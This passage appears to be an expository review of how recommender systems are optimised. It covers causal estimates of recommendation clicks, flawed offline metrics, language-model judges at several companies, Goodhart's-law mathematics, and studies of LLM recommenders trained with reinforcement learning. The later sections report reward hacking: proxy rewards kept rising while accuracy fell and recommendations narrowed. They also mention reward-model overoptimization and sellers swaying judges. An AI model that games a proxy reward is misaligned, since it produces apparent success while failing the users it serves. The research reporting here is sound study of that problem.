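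The study used browsing records from September 2013 to May 2014, covering 2.1 million users who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. Amazon's web addresses showed whether a visitor had reached a page through a recommendation. The researchers looked for products that had a sudden surge of visitors while the products recommended on their pages had no matching surge in direct visits. Suppose, with invented figures, that a television appearance brings 1,000 extra visitors to a book's page. Clicks from there to a second book rise by 30, while direct visits to the second book stay flat. The recommendation then causes about 3 clicks per 100 visits. If 100 visits normally bring 12 clicks, the other 9 come from people who already wanted both books.

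Over more than 4,000 products, the actual estimate was also about 3%, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. About 30% of product page views came through recommendations of all kinds. If the same proportion holds for all of them, recommendations caused roughly 8% of page views. This agrees with a 2012 randomised experiment they cite, in which a Latin American shopping site turned recommendations on or off for 600,000 users and found that recommendations increased page views by 5–9%.

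"At least" is too strong, because the estimate is biased in both directions. The calculation applies the click rate from the surge to every ordinary visit, including visits by people who would have gone on to the second product anyway, which overstates the recommender's effect. But requiring flat demand for the recommended products also selected less interesting ones, which understates it. The surging products were unusually popular and included a disproportionate number of e-books. The data also covered only page views, because the toolbar could not reliably identify purchases.

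Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016), in *Split-door criterion*, analyzed the same nine months of Amazon browsing records with a method that did not need surges. They looked for 15-day periods in which visits to a product were statistically independent of direct visits to the product recommended beside it. In more than 7,000 such cases, the click rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% in a simple count over all pairs. Between 50% and 80% of the clicks would have happened anyway, depending on the category. The method covered a wider range of products, but the results are hardly an independent confirmation because they come from the same data.

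Later figures from streaming services are quite different. Aridor and colleagues, citing a 2015 paper, say recommendations drive about 80% of viewing hours on Netflix. That figure counts where plays began, like the 30% at Amazon. The simulated loss from switching to random recommendations was 16%, but random titles are still recommendations, and Zielnicki and colleagues expect the real loss would be larger once users stopped trusting the homepage. Vlontzos and colleagues say 93% of Spotify's recommendations led people to something new, though their test does not establish that figure. They suggest the share might be high because listeners who don't follow an artist closely have few other reliable ways to discover new work. An Amazon shopper who wants a hat, by contrast, can search for one. The share of wasted recommendations probably depends a great deal on how easily users can find things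 on their own, so the Amazon figure is a poor guide to other services.

### Why predicting the next item has the same flaw

Teams screen new policies with offline metrics such as recall at K, the share of users whose hidden last item is among the model's top K predictions. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes testing on withheld data as the dominant approach in research.

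The hidden item is something the user chose without the model's recommendation. In the invented phone shop, suppose the hidden purchase is a case for 30% of phone buyers and a repair guide for 1%. With K = 1, a model that always recommends the case scores 30%, and one that always recommends the guide scores 1%. On the live site, though, recommending the guide would add five times as many sales as recommending the case. The offline test therefore repeats the error in the training objective, because both use the same kind of data.

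*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) argues that metrics such as recall at K cannot estimate click rate offline. Click rate depends on which recommendations users saw, so estimating it requires data on how users responded to recommendations, which recall at K does not use. The paper cites several studies in which such metrics did not correlate well enough with live experiment results.

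Scoring against a hidden set especially penalizes good unfamiliar items. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) explains that a model gets no credit for recommending a relevant item outside that set. A novel that the user would have loved but had never heard of counts as a mistake, just like one she would have hated. A model can avoid such mistakes by recommending what people already find without help.

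The hidden item may also be something an earlier recommender suggested, as in the Yandex.Music data, where nearly half the listens came from recommendations. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) objects that next-click prediction ties both training and evaluation to past behaviour and to whatever influenced it. A model can then score well by imitating the earlier recommender.

Education is an extreme case because teachers and learning platforms often decide the order of exercises, so the next activity in a log may involve little choice by the student. *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (2026) found that accuracy on public educational logs depends mainly on how well a method reproduces that order. On long, strongly sequenced histories, a simple rule based on which activity usually follows which beat a more elaborate model of the learner. Language models of up to 7 billion parameters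 did no better as they got larger, though much larger ones might. The paper recommends continuing to test offline but comparing every method with such simple rules, because a high score is not evidence of personalisation if a simple rule does at least as well.

Companies seem to know that these scores are weak evidence. Aouali and colleagues report that at many companies an editorial team reviews a new model's recommendations before any live test, and that a model with a worse offline score sometimes goes ahead because its recommendations look sensible.

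## Language-model judgements as the objective

An editor who looks over a new model's recommendations may spot a strange one that no offline metric would catch, but has time to check only a few. A language model can read the same titles and descriptions in bulk. Recommender teams use such models in three main ways:

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Where it enters the pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
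| Text similarity | Two texts, such as a user's history and an item's description | A number, usually cosine similarity | Retrieval, or the score that training maximises |
| Offline judge | A user's history and the recommendations of one or more systems | A verdict on each item or a preferred system, often with a written reason | Before the A/B test, as an offline metric |
| Judge as teacher | A user or a search query, and one item | A label or score | The ranking model's training data, or the live ranking score |

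Text similarity and a teacher model's labels become pseudo-utilities as soon as a team trains on them. An offline judge only helps to choose which system to test, but if engineers keep adjusting a system until it scores well with the judge, that score becomes an objective too.

### Text similarity in an advertising system

Kuaishou uses text similarity to train a language model for its advertising business. *Taiji* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has been live since May 2026 and serves over 400 million users a day. The model takes a user's profile and 50 most recent interactions with ads, writes out its reasoning, and predicts what the user will buy next. Training rewards it for a high cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the predicted item and the item the user bought, so predicting a linen bedspread earns partial credit if the user bought a cotton one.

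Training also uses another score, the probability that the user will click on the predicted item and buy it, as estimated by Kuaishou's existing ad-ranking model. The two scores can conflict, so Li and colleagues adjust the scores' weights during training, giving a score more weight when the changes that would raise it would also raise the other. This raised the trained model's accuracy at predicting the broadest product category from 21.8% with fixed equal weights to 24.3%, but raised the estimated click-and-purchase rate by only 0.7%.

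The system converts the language model's output into features for the live ad ranker, which chooses the ads. It also gives the ranker the last 100 actions of whichever other user received the most similar output. In a one-week A/B test with 10% of traffic in each group, the value delivered to advertisers rose by 2.83% and Kuaishou's revenue by 3.30%. Each figure is exactly the sum of the gains listed for the two kinds of feature, so Li and colleagues may have added up separate results. The test also does not isolate the effect of the similarity score, since the new features depend on the whole training process. Both metrics measure money, so the test does not show whether users were better off.

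### Do judges agree with people?

*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study at Spotify, compared text similarity and a language-model judge with listeners' own opinions. The language model GPT-4.1 summarised 90 days of each person's listening as a short profile of topics, habits and preferred formats, then judged from the profile and an episode's details whether the episode was a good fit. The 47 participants rated three episodes from each of two recommenders without knowing which recommender had picked them, which produced 277 ratings.

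Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement as the probability that an episode the listener considered a good fit scores higher than one she did not, where 0.5 is chance. The judge scored 0.64. Cosine similarity between the profile and the episode's text scored 0.49, so in this study text similarity did not predict which episodes listeners considered a good fit, though that result comes from one fairly simple embedding model.

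Each participant also said which recommender suited them better. The judge agreed with 31 of the 47, or 66%, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 80%. Text similarity agreed with 24. Eight participants called it a tie but the judge did so only once, so at least seven of its 16 disagreements involved a listener with no preference. The judge was also lenient, approving 17% of the episodes against the listener's opinion. Some participants said they had also considered the host, the tone or how familiar the show was, which a profile of topics and habits can easily omit.

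Que, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to counter this leniency in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* by instructing their judge to reject every item unless the evidence for it was overwhelming. They used two datasets in which no recommender had decided what people saw. In KuaiRec, about 1,400 users gave feedback on all 3,300 videos, and in Coat, 290 users each rated 16 randomly chosen coats. Que and colleagues trained fewer than ten recommenders on ordinary logs, then checked whether the judge's ranking of them matched the ranking based on these more complete data.

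For the top 20 recommendations on KuaiRec, the rank correlation (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relationship) was 0.86 with the judge and 0.26 with ordinary held-out data. On Coat, the judge's correlation ranged from 0.93 for the top three items to 0.38 for the top ten, and was higher than that of the held-out data in each case. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few recommenders. Without the strict instruction, one correlation on Coat fell from 0.76 to 0.38, although another rose slightly. On KuaiRec, a video counted as a good recommendation if the user had watched it at least twice, so the correlation there measures agreement with users' behaviour rather than their stated opinions.

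A language model can misjudge many items and still compare recommender systems well. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* had a language model rate films that 500 MovieLens users had already rated. Its ratings were off by 0.6 to 1.1 points on average, on a scale that goes up to five. Yet ranking 31 recommender configurations by these ratings gave almost the same order as ranking them by the human ones. If errors affect all the systems alike, they largely cancel out in the comparison, but they don't cancel out in the same way when a model trains on the ratings, because it learns from each label.

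The same paper then used the judge to fill in missing ratings in an attempt to reduce the advantage that offline metrics give to recommenders of popular items. This worked on MovieLens with most prompts, but it increased the advantage on Goodbooks, a dataset limited to 10,000 well-known books. A judge validated on one catalogue may therefore fail on another. *Dear Algo* (2026) similarly recommends, for judges in general, validating the whole combination of model, prompt, rating scale and threshold, because changing any of these can change the verdicts.

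### Good arguments for both answers

In the Netflix study *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language-model judge predict whether an individual member would play something from a homepage row or skip the row. They gave the judge the member's viewing history, the time and device, and the titles in the row. They took the correct answers from members' scrolling. If a member played a title from the fourth row, that row counted as "play" and the three rows above it as "skip".

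They first asked a capable language model to argue for both outcomes in 1,246 cases, so one argument in each pair was wrong. They then removed every pair in which either argument misdescribed a title, invented something in the viewing history or attributed an unsupported trait to the member. This left 960 pairs (77%), so in most cases the model could write a factually sound argument for something that did not happen.

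One member, for example, had recently watched light-hearted films but had a long history of watching intense drama. The argument for "play" was based on the recent films and the argument for "skip" on the older ones, and the member skipped. About 95% of the surviving pairs involved a similar choice: recent or long-term viewing, one taste or the full range, popular or niche titles, new or familiar ones. Ziabari and colleagues call the problem bidirectional rationalization.

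The experiment shows that a convincing reason is weak evidence for a verdict. It did not test whether the model could pick the likelier outcome, because the researchers told it which side to argue. The result also weakens one of Que and colleagues' findings. Their three human raters found about 80% of the judge's written reasons persuasive, but they might also have been persuaded by some of the reasons for the opposite verdict.

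### Why prompting was not enough

For the prediction test, Netflix used Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run in production. Half of the test cases were plays and half were skips, but without further training the model predicted "play" three times as often as "skip". Ziabari and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of information about how often Netflix members take up a recommended row.

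They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises this kind of imbalance. For each answer, precision is the share of the judge's predictions of that answer that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for "play" and the F1 for "skip". Suppose there are 100 plays and 100 skips. A judge predicts "play" 150 times and is right 85 times, and predicts "skip" 50 times and is right 35 times. For "play", precision is 57%, recall is 85% and F1 is 0.68. For "skip", the figures are 70%, 35% and 0.47, so macro-F1 is 0.57. A judge that always predicted "play" would be right half the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.33, because its F1 for "skip" would be zero.

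These are the main results, with each change relative to the untrained model giving a direct answer:

| Judge | Change in macro-F1 | "Play" predictions per "skip" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, direct answer | n/a | 3.01 |
| Untrained, asked whether the member will skip | −26.8% | 20.08 |
| Untrained, asked to analyse viewing habits | −28.8% | 34.23 |
| Untrained, asked to list pros and cons | +0.8% | 0.90 |
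| Untrained, asked to reason first | +4.2% | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | +12.2% | 1.79 |
| Preference training on answers | +28.4% | 0.70 |
| Both kinds of training, answers only | +30.6% | 0.78 |
| Both kinds of training, with reasons | +32.2% | 1.05 |

The best of the ten prompts helped only a little, and most of the elaborate ones made the judgements worse. The pros-and-cons prompt nearly eliminated the bias towards "play", but macro-F1 barely changed, so the judge was still often wrong about which rows members would play. A prompt writer can instruct the model to weigh recent viewing against older viewing, but can't specify which usually better predicts what Netflix members play unless somebody already knows.

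Training supplied that information. In fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct answer. In preference training, it was given both the correct and the incorrect answer and learned to make the correct one more probable relative to the other. For the versions with reasons, a larger model wrote an argument for each outcome, and training favoured the argument that matched what the member did. The best judge came within 0.1% of the macro-F1 of Netflix's production evaluator, a neural network that depends on many hand-built features.

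A 32% gain would raise the invented judge described above from 0.57 to about 0.76, though Netflix published only relative changes. The gain probably overstates what training would add to a stronger model, because the starting point was a small model from 2024. Parity with the production evaluator is more useful, because Netflix could then replace the hand-built features with plain text without losing accuracy. But the study did not check whether policies the judge prefers win A/B tests.

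The written reasons added very little accuracy, since training on the answers alone already achieved 30.6%. They may still help engineers find errors. But the larger model was given the outcome it had to explain, so the judge learned to write plausible explanations of behaviour, which may not be the real reasons a member pressed play. Kuaishou's training data have the same weakness, because a larger model was shown what the user bought before it wrote the reasoning.

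### Judges as teachers

Apple uses a judge's ratings to train the model that ranks App Store search results, whereas none of the judges in the comparisons above changed what users saw. Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Search Relevance*, had plenty of click and download data but few human ratings of how well an app matched a search. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on those ratings. On other human-rated examples, its F1 was 0.80, compared with 0.29 for the same model without fine-tuning and 0.38 for an untuned model ten times larger.

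Apple then used the tuned model to label millions of pairs of searches and apps, and added these labels to the clicks and downloads in the ranker's training data. In a worldwide A/B test, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24%. The gains were largest on rare searches, which have few clicks to learn from. Offline, agreement with human relevance ratings hardly changed (from 0.867 to 0.868 for the top result, on a scale up to 1), while agreement with clicks and downloads rose from 0.646 to 0.652. The labels may therefore have helped mostly by improving the ranker's predictions of which apps people were likely to download.

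Search is easier to judge than recommendation because the user has typed what she wants. Fabbri and colleagues note that a recommender has to infer this from behaviour. *S-GRec* (2026), which uses a language model's judgements to train a recommender, warns that these judgements can be noisy and can contradict business rewards, so simply adding the two makes training unstable.

On the social network X, a language model's judgement of a post may directly affect the post's live ranking. The feed ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted engagements, according to *x algorithm*, the description xAI published with the code. The code also includes a classifier that gives each post a quality score and a "slop" score, and another that rates replies from 0 to 3. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Mehmet Aras could not determine from the code how the live feed uses these scores.

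Peter Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that, in a later release, X's language model Grok labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. The system looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed. According to X's description, the ranking does not count predicted replies for a post with the reply label. Grok's labels therefore determine which engagement predictions the ranking ignores, rather than estimating how good a post is. One final switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is active, though he thinks it probably is.

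### Netflix's explanation judge

Netflix also uses language-model judges to check the short explanations that accompany some recommendations, such as a line saying a holiday romance resembles one the member has watched. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe three judges, one for each condition that every explanation must meet. Netflix tuned the judges' instructions on about 900 explanations that people had marked as passing or failing, giving three times as much weight to catching bad explanations as to passing good ones.

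A language model writes each explanation and the judges check it. If the explanation fails, the model gets the judges' reasons and tries again, up to three times, after which the system drops the explanation. More than 75% of explanations eventually passed. Because the reasons guide the next draft, Netflix also tuned the judges to reject bad explanations for the same reasons as people did. Every week during the live test, at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations. Each judge's rate of agreement with the majority had to be no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's, and the judges met this standard throughout.

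Kong and colleagues consider high ratings from the judges necessary but not sufficient, since a well-written, accurate explanation might still be useless. They therefore ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members who used the mobile app. Compared with no explanations, the new ones increased viewing of titles that members had not watched before by 0.2%, and sessions in which a member found something to play by 0.3%, both statistically significant. The test supports showing these explanations, but it didn't measure how much the judges contributed, because no group received unchecked explanations. Kong and colleagues plan to use the judges' verdicts to train the model that writes the explanations, but have not yet done so.

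### What should a judge learn from?

A language-model judge needs an outside standard to have a sound way of choosing between two reasonable readings of a user's history, but each available standard has a drawback. Netflix used plays as the standard, and its judge learned to predict what members play, whether or not they were glad they did. If a misleading thumbnail persuades many people to start a film they dislike, a judge trained on plays will learn to rate that film highly. Any recommender trained on plays has the same flaw, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence that a recommendation is good.

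Mixing the two kinds of signal does not avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide what happens when they conflict. Kuaishou lets an algorithm set the weights, then checks the result against revenue and advertiser value. Training a recommender heavily on a language-model judge's scores also risks teaching it to exploit the judge's mistakes, and sellers can write item descriptions to sway the judge.

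Human ratings worked well as a standard for Apple's search results and Netflix's explanations. In both cases, trained raters could apply shared guidelines, since whether an app matches a search depends little on who is searching. But no outside rater can say whether a particular listener would enjoy a particular podcast. Spotify asked the listeners themselves, which brought its study closer to measuring user value than any judge trained on clicks or plays. However, the participants rated episodes from a description and an audio sample. The study's 277 ratings are also far too few to train a judge for a whole service, though they are enough for a rough check of one.

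## What optimisation does to a proxy

A proxy can track user value well across a whole catalogue and still be a poor guide to the few items a recommender shows. The recommender shows the highest-scoring items, and an item can score highly either because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. A proxy may also omit something users care about, and optimising for the proxy can then take slots and attention away from what it omits. Both failures can happen without anyone gaming the system.

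### Selection on error

Suppose that a proxy score P is an item's value to the user, V, plus an error e. Across the catalogue, V has a normal (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and variance σ_V². The error is also normal, with mean 0 and variance σ_e², and is independent of V. To find the average value of items with a given score p, write V as a multiple of the score plus a remainder,

V = kP + R

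and choose k so that R and P are uncorrelated. Their covariance is σ_V² − k(σ_V² + σ_e²), which is zero when

k = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²)

R and P are jointly normal, so if they are uncorrelated they are also independent, and the score carries no information about R. The expected value of R is therefore μ − kμ at every score, and

E[V | P = p] = kp + μ − kμ = μ + k(p − μ)

If value and error have equal variances, k is one-half. An item that scores 30 points above average is then expected to be only 15 points better than average, with error accounting for the other 15 points.

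The overstatement grows with the number of items to choose from. In the table below, the average item has a value of 50, value and error each have a standard deviation of 10, and the system picks the item with the highest score.

| Items to choose from | Average top score | Average value of that item | Average value of the best item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 65 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 75 |
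| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 82 |

With 1,000 items, the score overstates the chosen item's value by about 23 points, compared with 11 points for ten items. But the chosen item also gets better as the catalogue grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that this kind of error alone can never make the true outcome fall as the proxy rises. In their experiments, they optimised a language model's answers against the scores of one model and used a larger model in place of human judgement. The scores from the larger model rose at first and then fell, so something other than independent normal error must have been involved.

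In a recommender, the size of the error also varies between items, so the item with the top score may not be the best choice. Suppose a well-known lamp scores 75 with an error standard deviation of 5, and a new lamp with little data scores 80 with an error standard deviation of 20. For the well-known lamp, k is 100/125 = 0.8 and the expected value is 70. For the new one, k is 100/500 = 0.2 and the expected value is 56, so a system that sorts by raw score picks the lamp with the lower expected value.

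A team that knows the variances can rank by expected value. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in designing artificial agents, describes selection on error as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, though the full calculation often takes too much computation. *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems* goes further and ranks items by a conservative estimate of their reward, an approach it tests in simulations. This puts new items at a disadvantage, because their scores are the most uncertain and they therefore get fewer chances to collect the data that would reduce that uncertainty.

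### Rare but very large errors

The results are worse if errors are usually modest but occasionally very large. Suppose one item in 1,000 in the same catalogue has a misleading thumbnail that adds 60 points to its score and nothing to its value. The top 10% of items by score have an average value of 62, and the top 1% average 67. But the top 0.1% average only 58, because about three-quarters of them have misleading thumbnails. Without those thumbnails, the average would have been 74.

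*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves general results about the correlation between proxy and goal among only the items with the highest proxy scores. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, this correlation approaches zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the correlation can become negative, in which case further selection does harm.

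They also give a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are not especially rare. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selection may become counterproductive once the selected fraction falls below √(1/ρ² − 1). For a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, the proxy remains useful down to roughly one item in 50 billion. A recommender that shows ten items out of a million selects the top 0.001%, so its results depend heavily on how often very large errors occur, which the overall correlation does not measure.

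Errors can also depend on value, for example if the worst videos have the most exaggerated titles. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows that, with normal distributions, raising the proxy still raises the goal as long as value varies more than error does. If c is the covariance between value and error, the multiplier becomes

k = (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_e² + 2c)

k is negative only if c is below −σ_V², which is impossible when value has the larger variance. Because k is the same at every score, a negative k would mean that higher scores predict lower value across the whole catalogue. A normal model therefore cannot represent a proxy that works at first and then fails.

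### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how such a reversal can happen without any random error. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and a person's utility U(s) increases with each of them. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value, or floor. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine gradually changes the state until the proxy is as high as possible.

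If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly and use the resource this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Lowering the omitted attributes may still be worthwhile overall, but the main theorem gives a condition under which it eventually is not. The condition is that, for each utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). This is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that full optimisation of any incomplete proxy leaves the person with utility u or less, however low u is, if the floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe the condition as a world in which a large enough change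 in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns help produce such a world, because each further gain in a proxy attribute is worth less while the omitted attribute can keep falling.

Their example is a content recommender whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point with high diversity and well-being.

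| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the third row, the proxy is a good guide to utility. After that, each step raises the proxy and lowers utility. Utility falls by almost two points as the proxy rises by its last 0.14 points.

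The theorem allows an unlimited loss, but the loss in this example is limited because the example does not quite meet the theorem's assumptions. Squaring makes a strongly negative attribute use as much of the resource as a strongly positive one, so the machine gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero.

### How well the model fits recommenders

Those two assumptions clearly hold for recommenders, because every objective leaves something out and every slate has a limited number of slots. It is less clear that all the attributes compete with each other. Removing broken listings helps both revenue and users, and satisfied users may return and spend more. The theorem allows for early gains like these but assumes that they run out.

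Some omitted attributes also probably can't fall far enough to outweigh the gains. A shopper can ignore a row of badly chosen lamps, for example. A social feed might do more harm to someone's well-being, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much. A recommender can only choose from existing items, which limits how far it can trade one attribute for another. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed proxy and full optimisation, whereas companies revise their proxies and only partially optimise them. The theorem gives good reason to expect losses if a team keeps optimising one incomplete proxy, but it doesn't show whether a particular system has passed the turning point.

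Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes can prevent the loss. The machine can keep all the omitted attributes constant, in which case a suitably chosen proxy rises only when utility does. Or the person can keep updating the proxy so that it always covers the attributes where an extra unit of resource would currently add the most utility. In the example, these are revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, at which point the person should stop. This second guarantee requires small steps and a machine that lowers omitted attributes only when that raises the proxy.

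Both remedies are hard to apply to a recommender. A company would need to measure well-being to hold it constant or to know when it has become the priority, but well-being was left out of the objective because it was hard to measure.

### Rewards that rose while accuracy fell

In recent experiments with language-model recommenders, a proxy diverged from an offline measure of accuracy during training. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small language model to predict the next item from a user's history. The method, ReRe, uses reinforcement learning. For each history, the model generates 16 candidate items, and each receives a reward. Training then makes the candidates with above-average rewards more likely.

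They compared several rewards. The simplest was 1 for naming the item the user chose next and 0 for anything else. ReRe adds a ranking term that penalises wrong items more heavily when the model gave them a higher probability. A third reward measured how similar the candidate's text was to the correct item's, much like the similarity reward in Kuaishou's advertising system. The fourth, a collaborative reward, was the candidate's score from SASRec, a conventional recommender that uses a neural network to predict a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones.

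The table gives the hit rate (recall at 10) for two sets of Amazon reviews. The last row is for SASRec alone.

| Reward used in training | Industrial and scientific products | Toys and games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match plus ranking term | 17.1% | 11.3% |
| Exact match | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Text similarity | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| SASRec's score | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| None (SASRec itself) | 10.9% | 5.8% |

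The similarity and collaborative rewards kept rising even as accuracy declined. Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that training increases a reward without achieving the reward's purpose. The language model trained on SASRec's scores ended up less accurate than SASRec itself.

The comparison favours exact match, because that reward measures the same thing as the hit rate. If a model trained on text similarity names a nearly identical product, the hit rate doesn't count it, even if the user would have been equally happy with it. The results therefore show that the two denser rewards were poor proxies for the offline metric, which is itself only a proxy for user value.

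Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in *MiniOneRec*, an open-source system of the same type. When they replaced the ranking term in their reward with SASRec's score, accuracy dropped significantly while the reward kept rising. They too suspected reward hacking. The two papers share four authors and one dataset, so their results are not independent. Neither paper established what the models had learned to exploit.

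### The part of the score that is the same for everyone

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated that question with a controlled experiment in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. They used Amazon reviews of beauty products (15,750 test users and 7,819 items) and of sports and outdoor products (19,679 users and 10,052 items). They first trained a language model with half a billion parameters to predict the next item in users' histories, then trained it with 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward came from the scores of a SASRec model that was frozen during training.

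After reinforcement learning, the recommendations were much more concentrated. In the beauty data, the number of different products the model ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837, while the hit rate went from 8.51% to 8.43%, which was not a statistically significant change. In the sports data, the number of first-ranked products fell from 840 to 169, or about one for every 116 users, and the hit rate fell from 4.73% to 4.18%, which was statistically significant.

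Even in the beauty data, where the average was stable, the hit rate fell from 3.46% to 3.15% among people whose hidden item was of middling popularity. In the sports data, it fell by more than half for this group, from 1.23% to 0.54%.

SASRec's scores varied between users. When Li and colleagues used SASRec directly to rank the catalogue, 3,407 different beauty products and 1,356 different sports products ranked first for at least one user. Reinforcement learning alone did not cause the narrowing either. With random numbers as the reward and everything else the same, the number of different products ranked first hardly changed.

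Li and colleagues therefore split each score into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here r(u, i) is SASRec's score for item i given user u's history, m(i) is the item's average score across many users' histories, and ε(u, i) is the remainder specific to this user. Suppose a shampoo averages 6 and a beard oil averages 2. For Ana, SASRec gives the shampoo 5.5 and the beard oil 5. Her remainders are −0.5 and +3, so she likes the shampoo less than the average user does and the beard oil much more.

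They estimated the averages from 4,000 histories and trained separate models on each part. The table shows results for the main versions, each averaged over three training runs except the starting model.

| Reward | Beauty: products ranked first | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: products ranked first | Sports: hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
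| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Exact match plus ranking term | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| Full SASRec score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Item's average only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| User-specific remainder only | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| Remainder, rescaled for each item | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

Training on the averages alone almost eliminated variety, while training on the remainder alone produced far more variety than training on the full score. When Li and colleagues doubled the weight on the average, the number of different beauty products ranked first fell to 358. This is strong evidence that the average contributes to the narrowing, although the experiment does not measure how much of it the average explains.

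One plausible mechanism is that an item's average reward is easier to learn than the user-specific parts. An item with a high average earns a good reward for almost every user, so training repeatedly pushes the model towards it. The user-specific parts push the model in different directions for different users, and it has to learn who likes what before they can raise its reward.

If so, the narrowing happened because the language model learned the part of the score that most users share, not because it maximised the reward too thoroughly. A recommender that maximised this reward perfectly would put SASRec's top choice first for every user, and so show 3,407 different beauty products in first place. Perfect optimisation would not have improved accuracy, however, since SASRec's hit rate on its own was only 6.95%.

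### Subtracting the average

To correct the rewards, the team estimates each item's average score once before training, then subtracts it from every reward for that item. The rescaled version also divides the result by the standard deviation of the item's scores, so that items whose scores vary widely between users do not dominate. Neither version requires retraining SASRec.

The correction resembles lift, which divides co-occurrence by popularity. It has a similar drawback, since an item may have a high average because most people like it. In the invented example, SASRec rates the shampoo slightly above the beard oil for Ana, but the corrected reward is much higher for the beard oil. If SASRec's ratings are right, the correction makes her recommendation worse.

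For beauty products, subtracting the average lowered the hit rate by about 0.3 percentage points compared with the full score, a small but statistically significant loss. For sports products, it raised the hit rate from 4.18% to 4.33%, and rescaling raised it further to 4.64%, still below the starting model's 4.73%. For users with hidden items of middling popularity, the rescaled reward gave hit rates of 4.01% for beauty and 1.49% for sports, both higher than before reinforcement learning.

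A partial correction may be the better compromise. Subtracting half of each average gave a hit rate of 8.50% and left 1,349 different beauty products ranked first, slightly more than in the starting model. A simple penalty on popular items did about as well on that dataset, with 8.52% and 1,377 products. For sports, both approaches gave much less variety than subtracting the full average, with 364 and 349 products. Keeping the model closer to its starting point, a standard safeguard in reinforcement learning, hardly helped in either dataset.

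All these results come from models that represent each item as a short sequence of codes derived from its description. Li and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a single arbitrary code per item. The full score again reduced the variety of recommendations, from 857 products to 544 for beauty and from 463 to 168 for sports. The corrections increased both variety and hit rates compared with the full score, but for sports the better correction brought variety back only to 366 products. Recommendations also narrowed when each of three other collaborative models replaced SASRec, and with two larger language models on the beauty data. With the larger models, the hit rate rose slightly as recommendations narrowed, so a team tracking only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

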